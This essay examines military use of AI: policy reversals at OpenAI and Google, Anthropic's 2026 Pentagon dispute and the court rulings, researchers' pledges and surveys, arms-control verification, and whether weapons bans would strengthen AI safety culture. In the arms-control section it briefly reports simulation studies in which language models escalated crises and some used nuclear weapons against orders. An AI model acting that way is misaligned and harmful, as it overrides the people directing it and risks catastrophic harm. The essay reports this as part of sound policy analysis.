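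OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from the banned uses in its usage policy on 10 January 2024. It still banned using its service to develop or use weapons, but said some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. That December it agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons company, on defences against drones. On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the list of forbidden applications from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

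By July 2025 the Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Within about eighteen months, military contracts had replaced the strongest company bans on military work.

Like the weapons conventions, OpenAI's revised rule allowed protective work and prohibited weapons. But a government that wants to leave the CWC has to give the other members notice and explain why, whereas OpenAI and Google changed their own rules by editing a web page.

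### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had also loosened its terms for national security customers. Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the terms allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most reliable account of what happened next, because it rests mostly on undisputed facts.

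In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but not those two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, he said, the Department would label it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

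Anthropic objected partly because, as Amodei told officials, Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with. He also said that dropping the limits would betray the purpose for which he and his colleagues had founded the company.

The Pentagon's main argument was about authority. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. Officials also considered the restrictions unnecessary because military policy and legislation already covered the subject, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. Writing for a conservative policy institute, Thayer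 (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but that the military faces operational uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not have switched Claude off in the middle of an operation, which weakens Thayer's point. The limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and no direct view of what the Department did with the model. Hegseth's threats were also hard to reconcile, since he had proposed to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Nobody disputed that the Department could buy from someone else.

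The courts have split, because the government used two different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the President and Hegseth had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, a separate exclusion of Claude under a 2018 procurement law (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the Department's view that Claude posed the kind of risk that law covers (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had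 not answered by mid-October.

OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's agreement still reflected principles against mass domestic surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. He added that the Pentagon had put both principles into law and policy. On that reasoning, the limits would last only until the government changed those rules.

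When a contract permits every lawful use, the law matters more than the supplier's ethical objections. If Congress or a treaty prohibited autonomous weapons, the same clause would exclude them for every company, and none would lose business to a rival willing to supply them. The American position in Geneva therefore affects what American companies can refuse at home.

When Occidental Chemical refused to supply the army in 1990, it had an easier time than Anthropic did. The US government was then negotiating a ban on chemical weapons, and Occidental was withholding only one ingredient. Anthropic wanted to keep selling its AI while controlling some of its uses, which a customer is more likely to resent.

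### Letters, pledges and surveys

AI researchers who refuse military work have mostly done so by signing pledges. In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, published a pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. More than 2,000 people signed, including DeepMind's founders. Hassabis could sign it in 2018 and defend Google's new principles in 2025 without contradicting himself, because the pledge does not cover other military work. The biologists' pledge of 1987 had a similar gap.

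Staff have sometimes asked for more than that. The Maven letter said that Google "should not be in the business of war". In May 2024, nearly 200 people at DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations, but Google kept the contracts. Open protest had become riskier by then. A month earlier, Google had dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter on the Pentagon dispute, asking their companies to hold to the two limits that Anthropic was defending. Many of them may object to military work more broadly, but they asked for what they thought they could win.

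The Maven letter is the only one of these that clearly changed a contract. At the time, Google had little military business to lose and few competitors for its employees. People who sign letters are a small, self-selected part of a large workforce, so surveys are a better guide to what AI researchers in general think, although the main surveys are now old.

In autumn 2019 Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 replied. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. They objected much less to other military work, and least of all to logistics. They also had little trust in national militaries to shape AI in the public interest. In a smaller survey published in 2020 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, most of the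 160 American AI professionals surveyed were positive or neutral about working with the Defense Department.

These results are compatible, since someone can be willing to help the Pentagon schedule aircraft repairs but unwilling to build a machine that picks its own targets. They suggest that AI researchers would support a ban on autonomous weapons far more readily than a ban on all military use. But fewer than a fifth of the researchers Zhang's team invited replied, and the Georgetown sample was small and entirely American. Both surveys were also done before language models became military products. No survey of similar size seems to have repeated the questions since Anthropic's dispute, which may have made some researchers warier of the Pentagon and convinced others that refusing is pointless.

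### Should AI researchers lead arms control?

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, ask researchers to help with arms control rather than refuse military work. They work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory whose staff surveyed knowledge of the BWC in 2008, and they presented the paper at a leading machine-learning conference in Seoul. They argue that treaties need technical ways to check compliance, that none exist for AI, and that diplomats cannot invent them without help from people who understand the systems.

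Their best example comes from a treaty on nuclear missiles. Two Soviet missiles looked the same from outside but carried different warheads, and the treaty banned only one of them. Experts built equipment that told them apart by measuring neutrons. Nobody can yet take a comparable measurement of an AI model to show a rival government that the model will not do something dangerous. Researchers who study the internal workings of models have not produced evidence that would convince their whole field, let alone an adversary.

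The paper's evidence that the danger is urgent is weaker. It cites experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five models in one study tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A later study of 12 models found that some used nuclear weapons against orders. These models are several generations old, and a simulated crisis is a poor guide to a real command system, where a recommendation must pass through officers and procedures before a launch. Still, the argument about verification would hold even if today's models behaved perfectly in such games, because a foreign government could not confirm that they did.

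Fujimoto and Benz propose research on tools for checking military AI, on how rival states and their AI systems could cooperate, and on ways to detect when people are losing control of military decisions. For verification, they suggest monitoring computing power, but only in military projects, to spare civilian AI the burden. They present the link between computing power and military risk as a hypothesis to test. Even if it holds, inspectors would first have to identify the military projects, without an equivalent of the list of chemicals that the OPCW can start from. That will be difficult when armed forces use versions of commercial models such as Claude.

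They address the objections that openness can reveal weaknesses to an enemy and that arms control is futile when interests conflict. They also admit that the BWC is a bad precedent, since governments failed for decades to agree on verification. They blame this failure on the mixture of public and private interests in biology, the worldwide spread of research skills and the peaceful uses of most of the work. They expect AI to be harder still, because software is intangible and changes quickly.

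They draw mainly on nuclear arms control and leave out the chemical treaties to keep the argument simple, though they acknowledge that private companies, not governments, are driving AI. Chemistry is a closer model in that respect, because the CWC's negotiators also needed help from private manufacturers. But AI companies that want the Pentagon's business have less reason to help than chemical companies had, since most of those sold nothing to the weapons programme.

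Fujimoto and Benz concede that governments may not be ready for arms control on AI, and recommend starting with confidence-building measures, which are voluntary information sharing like the BWC's yearly reports. They also point to the Pugwash conferences, whose members contributed to the chemical ban. The expert group's sessions in 2027 and 2028 are an obvious place for AI researchers to follow that example. Governments there will argue about what human control of a weapon means in practice, and many of the delegates have never built or tested an AI system.

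## Would a military-use ban strengthen or weaken safety culture in AI?

A treaty against autonomous weapons would give AI researchers firmer grounds for refusing to work on them. It would probably do much less to make their other work more careful, because in chemistry and biology the weapons bans and the safety habits mostly developed separately. A ban on all military use would change AI companies more, and some of those changes would make accidents harder to learn from.

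### What safety culture would look like in an AI company

Safety culture would show in what people do when caution goes against their interests. An engineer who sees a model get round a restriction during a test reports it, even if they set the test up badly. Managers stop a training run or postpone a release when the results worry them. The company publishes its failures so that competitors can avoid them, and gives outside auditors enough access to reach unfavorable conclusions.

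*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that a company cannot install safety habits as it would a component. Culture affects which safety actions people regard as available and legitimate, but people still have to take them. Some organisations stay safe with unreliable equipment because their staff know its weak points and manage them. A treaty could change what researchers regard as legitimate work, but people would still have to notice strange test results.

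AI companies write little about safety culture in their own documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies, and eight got 10 per cent or less for building a risk culture. Scores for letting staff speak up varied more. Microsoft got 75 per cent because its staff can report concerns anonymously and with protection from retaliation. These scores measure written policies, which may differ from practice, as they did with accident reporting at Detrick.

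Two disputes in 2026 tested such habits. In one, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude, partly because it considered one of the uses unsafe. Security Management's *Anthropic Refusal* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that autonomous weapons needed "proper guardrails, which don't exist today". The refusal put a $200 million contract at risk (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*). Anthropic's other limit, on mass surveillance of Americans, was mainly a matter of principle, so the dispute was about ethics as well as safety.

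Google's handling of the same issue is less encouraging. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to stop Google from signing a Pentagon agreement and later resigned. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that senior managers insisted Google would not give in, and that nobody evaluated a framework he had proposed. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but Google signed its own agreement. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Turner gives one side of a policy disagreement, and a company may listen to an objector and still decide against him. But an employee who gets no answer to a written proposal about a contract has some reason to expect no answer when he reports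 a fault.

### How a ban might help

The best-known argument that a ban fits how AI researchers see their profession comes from an open letter on autonomous weapons by the Future of Life Institute (2015). The institute compared AI researchers with chemists and biologists, few of whom want to make weapons out of their science. Most AI researchers, it wrote, likewise do not wish to work on autonomous weapons or to see other people "tarnish their field" with them. It added that chemists and biologists had broadly supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons.

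That is true of the later treaties, but it leaves out how the professions came to support them. American chemists first lobbied against the Geneva Protocol, and microbiologists could agree to praise the end of germ weapons only after Nixon had renounced them. The argument therefore holds in a limited form, since a clear national rule can settle a question that divides a profession, especially if opinion is already shifting.

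The evidence does not support the further claim that a shared identity makes people work more safely. In a 2021 thesis on the American germ weapons programme, Vogel describes microbiologists after 1970 as a community that preferred to forget its ties to Detrick. Someone who joined the society in 1980 could despise germ weapons without knowing what older colleagues had done or why they had thought it proper. Nothing in the record of laboratory accidents suggests that rejecting the weapons made anyone more willing to report a spill.

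The argument about secrecy has better support, as attendance at Detrick's safety conferences shows that safety knowledge spreads faster in the open. Barbeito and Kruse list eight organisations that sent people for the first time between 1955 and 1963, when some or all sessions required a secret clearance. Ten more joined in 1964, the first year without classified papers. The organisers also moved the meeting to a site outside the weapons programme that year, which may account for some of the increase.

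Secrecy was one obstacle, but Vogel also found that many civilian laboratory directors would not discuss their researchers' infections or kept no proper records of them. Detrick, a weapons laboratory, was more open about this subject than many university departments, and two Texas microbiologists who studied such infections relied on it as a major source of data. Its safety staff could publish partly because the army regarded safety as a side issue.

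It is unclear whether a ban brings openness. The safety conferences dropped classified papers five years before Nixon's renunciation. After the renunciation, the army's medical institute at Detrick did run as an unclassified research programme. But *Structuring Biodefense* (Okutani, 2007) reports that the government imposed secrecy again on important parts of biodefence after the attacks of 2001, although the ban had not changed.

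AI companies also keep secrets from their competitors, and no weapons treaty would stop that. A ban on weapons that act without human control would not remove all the military pressure on universities either. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) that academic freedom will suffer whether or not people control the weapons, as long as the weapons replace soldiers and become critical to warfare. On that view, a ban would have to cover much more than the expert group in Geneva is discussing to protect open research.

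A ban might also help staff refuse military work. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) argues that universities treat decisions about military grants, licences and partnerships as matters of individual preference, so researchers who resist lose money and career prospects. It proposes formal protection for people who refuse. A treaty would not supply that protection by itself, but employees could object that the work was illegal, which is much easier than objecting that it was wrong.

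The BWC did not help Soviet scientists refuse weapons work, since many who objected believed they could not safely resign. American scientists boycotted Fort Detrick's symposium in 1968 with no ban to support them. A treaty would help objectors only where they can already object without fear of prison, by turning a personal objection into a legal one. A treaty on autonomous weapons would also give researchers only the right to refuse work on an illegal weapon, not the right to stop a project that looks unsafe.

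Some people expect a ban to slow the race between countries, leaving more time for safety work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines an arms race with a patent race. In this model, closely matched rivals are especially dangerous, and safety spending can raise the risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. Removing the military rewards of winning could therefore, in principle, do more good than spending more on safety.

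The BWC did not end the biological arms race. The Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing, partly because, without inspections, it could suspect the Americans of cheating. The CWC, which has inspectors, did better, but by then the superpowers were already willing to destroy their stocks. It is therefore unclear whether a well-verified ban can slow a race that both sides still want to win. AI companies are also competing for civilian customers, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would not stop that competition.

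Treaty bodies can teach as well as inspect. The OPCW runs safety courses and supports peaceful chemistry in its member states, which Wasil and colleagues see as an incentive to join. Yet university chemists kept having serious accidents for reasons inspectors never examined, and most biologists have never learned what the BWC requires. Teaching under the treaties has so far failed to improve everyday safety. A treaty body for AI might do better if it had a safety office with money and technical staff, but the BWC's history gives little reason to assume that governments would pay for one.

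### How a ban might hurt

People may relax once they believe a rule protects them. Vogel gives a wartime example from a secret project on a Canadian island, where scientists were making a vaccine against a cattle disease. They asked for a device to scramble their telephone calls. Officials refused because experts could break the code and people who used such devices had "an undue sense of security" and spoke carelessly.

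Biologists seem to have similarly relaxed about misuse when the Asilomar organisers left germ weapons to the BWC. The argument that bans make people complacent holds for weapons but not for accidents, since the same meeting produced strict containment rules. An AI company might likewise stop asking how an army could misuse its model while continuing to test whether the model leaks customers' data.

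The strongest historical argument that a ban could weaken safety culture is the danger of secret programmes. The BWC gave the Soviet government a further reason to lie about the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, even to its own doctors. The argument holds, and it matters more for AI than for biology, because a government could run a banned model on ordinary computers without building anything like an anthrax factory.

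Another fear is that careful people will leave military projects to colleagues with fewer doubts. This is already happening without a ban. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned over the company's existing military contracts. EconoTimes also cited a BBC report that others had left or were preparing to leave. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) notes that some companies cite their employees' ethical concerns as a reason to avoid defence work, but found little research beyond individual cases.

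It is not known whether such departures make the remaining work less safe, and nobody has compared a laboratory's accidents before and after its objectors left. Arnold Wedum, who created Detrick's safety system, worked there for more than 20 years while it developed weapons, so someone can care a great deal about accidents without objecting to the purpose of the work. A narrow ban might even keep some careful people in military work, since those who object only to autonomous weapons could stay on other projects once the law banned those weapons. A ban on all military use would cause any secret project that survived to lose some careful people, because only those willing to break the law would work on it.

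Armed forces also fund safety work, and a ban could end that funding. Detrick's safety staff lost their main employer after the renunciation, although civilian money made up for at least part of the loss. The argument therefore holds for biology in 1970, but the setback was temporary.

It is less certain that armies demand more reliable AI than other customers, so the argument about lost demand is undecided for AI. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) must check whether each new weapon is legal. This duty would almost certainly cover a machine that finds and attacks its own targets, according to Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*. Lawyers disagree on whether it covers software that only advises an officer. A ban on autonomous weapons could therefore remove the systems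 that armies are most clearly obliged to examine and leave in place those they may not have to examine.

Rules can also replace judgement. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. "Normalization of deviance" means getting used to warning signs because nothing terrible has happened yet. The researchers argue that organisations can complete every safety procedure and still produce a catastrophe, and that AI companies face the same pressures.

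Experience in biology supports the argument that a ban can weaken safety culture, since the American rules on dangerous microbes give researchers a reason to keep quiet about accidental violations. But the fault lies in how officials design the rules, and Fort Detrick eventually rewrote its own to promise no retaliation against people who report violations. An AI treaty that punished every unintended breach would probably encourage concealment.

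The chemical and biological weapons treaties do not support critics' further concern that a weapons ban would draw attention from accidents to deliberate misuse. For 25 years after the BWC took effect, biologists discussed accidents much more than misuse, until the anthrax letters of 2001 changed this. The concern applies more to the American laws that followed the letters, because they put background checks and inventories ahead of preventing the mistakes that make up most reported incidents.

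### Does something else matter more?

A simpler explanation is that safety culture comes from accidents, legal liability and funders, and weapons bans hardly matter. This fits the evidence better than either of the other views. Vogel found that compensation claims were a growing problem for a San Francisco research foundation by the end of the 1930s, long before any ban on possessing germ weapons. Infections, workplace law and the conditions on NIH grants were later the main reasons Detrick's methods spread, and accidents prompted the main reforms in university chemistry.

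AI has fewer of these pressures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that mandatory reporting of AI incidents is concentrated in the European Union. It rightly adds that reporting comes too late to prevent the first accident, although it can limit the damage and reveal weak controls. Several public databases collect AI incidents, but nobody can count the incidents that companies don't disclose.

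AI also has no close equivalent of the NIH. Leading AI companies raise money from customers and investors, who may prefer quick releases to slow tests. A microbiologist had a personal reason to want a safety cabinet, because she was the person most likely to breathe in the germs, whereas a faulty model usually harms a customer or a stranger rather than the engineers who built it. Safety in AI would therefore have to depend more on liability and reporting laws than it did in biology.

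The third view explains safety habits well but does not explain why professions refuse weapons. It also does not rule out a treaty that creates pressure for safety, for instance by requiring members to investigate accidents, though neither convention did this. Funders do not always press for safety either. The funding for explosives research at Texas Tech came with no safety requirements.

### Lessons from the conventions, and where they stop applying

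People who draw lessons for AI from the BWC and CWC usually focus on how to make governments comply. Wasil and colleagues recommend strong verification, technical experts inside the governing body, and benefits for countries that join. They expect governments to accept openness about AI roughly in proportion to how dangerous those governments think it is. This is plausible, and suggests a serious accident might make strict inspections possible. But their cases are evidence about states' compliance, and a state can comply fully while its laboratories remain careless.

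The Future of Life Institute's letter drew the most direct lesson about researchers and described the chemical and biological treaties as successful. It did not mention the Soviet programme, which shows that a treaty can be popular with a profession and still fail to stop thousands of its members from building weapons. The drug designers who proposed a code modelled on the Hague guidelines drew a smaller lesson. Such a code would take little effort to try, but there is no evidence yet that the original guidelines worked.

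A broader objection is that AI is too different from older weapons for any of these lessons to help. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and lists the usual reasons: AI has uses throughout the economy, it is hard to detect, companies do much of the research, people disagree about the risks, and the technology changes fast. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close match. It can supply concepts, make it possible to discuss ambitious proposals, or show that a policy which worked elsewhere would fail for AI. This is a good reason to study the BWC as a warning, but it gives less support to the claim that a ban would give AI researchers a shared identity, because that claim depends on their being like chemists and biologists.

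The most important difference for a ban is that the same AI model can serve both civilian and military users. The CWC's limits on quantity would have no equivalent for AI, because a model that summarises medical notes can also summarise intercepted messages, and copying it costs almost nothing. The general purpose criterion would still make sense in law, but an inspector could learn very little from the model itself.

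Nixon could end the American biological weapons programme with an order because the army ran the laboratories. Companies are developing AI, so a government that wants to restrict military AI has to bargain with the firms that sell to it or pass laws that bind them. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, warn that these companies may undervalue national interests. But companies can also set limits before governments do, as Anthropic did.

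Armies also already use AI routinely, whereas most officers had a low opinion of germ weapons. Reinhold and colleagues describe how forces in the war between Russia and Ukraine use AI to intercept and translate communications. Israel has used a system called The Gospel to preselect targets in Gaza, and an American project aimed to cut the time between spotting a target and firing from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. Armies also use AI for logistics and maintenance. They would resist giving up these uses far more than the American army resisted giving up anthrax, so any treaty they accepted would contain large exceptions.

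Checking compliance with even a narrow ban would be harder than in chemistry. Some systems keep learning after deployment, so they may later behave differently from the version a reviewer approved. Reinhold and colleagues suggest that banning such learning may be justified in weapons that choose their own targets. Nuclear arms control is a weaker model than it was, since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

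### One company under two bans

Suppose an American company sells the same general AI model to businesses, the public and the Pentagon. Its Pentagon contract is worth up to $200 million and allows any lawful use. Suppose also that the United States joins a treaty banning weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, and writes the ban into domestic law.

The ban would reassure employees who object only to autonomous weapons, but it would not keep people like Liguori, who left over military contracts that already existed. Objections to military work can vary in scope. The questionnaire in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a survey of computer science students in Canada and the United States, let students say that military work did not concern them, that they would avoid teams serving the military directly or indirectly, or that they would avoid any company with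 military contracts. At a company with one general model, it is hard to avoid only the teams that serve the military, because almost everyone who improves the model indirectly improves what the Pentagon uses.

A ban would change little about what the company publishes. It would still keep its methods from competitors and could still publish failures in civilian use. Its model would still summarise intelligence on classified networks, where the company might not see the model's mistakes. The company would also lose any reason to study how the model fails when it selects targets on its own, although that knowledge might help people oversee the decision software that remained legal.

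The company would keep the income from its contract, and the law would also restrain its competitors. That would be much better than the 2026 dispute, in which Anthropic's competitors agreed to loosen their safeguards and Anthropic lost military business for refusing. In the appeals court's ruling against Anthropic, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that officials "reasonably feared" that the company might change Claude's design to stop it doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Officials would have less reason for that fear if Congress, rather than the supplier, set the limit.

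**Incident reporting.** If the model mistakes a bus for a missile launcher and an officer approves the strike, the treaty permits it because a person decided. The Pentagon may never tell the company about the mistake. But if a software fault makes a drone fire before the officer has answered, the accident looks like a breach of the treaty, which gives the army a new reason to hide it. Soviet officials had a similar reason to hide the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. Negotiators could make this less likely by letting governments report such failures without automatically admitting a violation, provided that they also had to fix the fault.

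A ban on all military use would affect the same company quite differently.

Under a ban, AI company employees who had planned to resign over Pentagon contracts would probably stay. Employees who believed in defending their country might leave, and if the government secretly continued military AI work, it would have good reason to recruit them. The company would also need staff to decide who counts as a military customer. An army hospital that wanted a scheduling program, for example, could be classified either way. Staff assigned to these decisions would not be testing the model for faults.

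Under a ban, an AI company could discuss its failures more freely, since it would no longer have to protect a military customer's secrets. It would still keep commercial secrets. If a government kept a forbidden programme, its engineers could not publish anything about it, much as Biopreparat's scientists could not describe the purpose of their research.

The company would lose its $200 million contract and any later military sales. A large company with many civilian customers could probably absorb the loss, but a small defence supplier might close. Investors who doubted that foreign competitors had stopped selling to their own armed forces might also press the company to move faster in civilian markets, and the race would continue there.

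Under a ban, every legal user would be a civilian, so an AI company could investigate all the incidents it learned about. But soldiers could still open ordinary accounts or run models that anyone can download. They would have to conceal their jobs, and they could not report a dangerous failure without revealing an illegal use, so the engineers who knew the model best would be unlikely to learn how it had failed in war.
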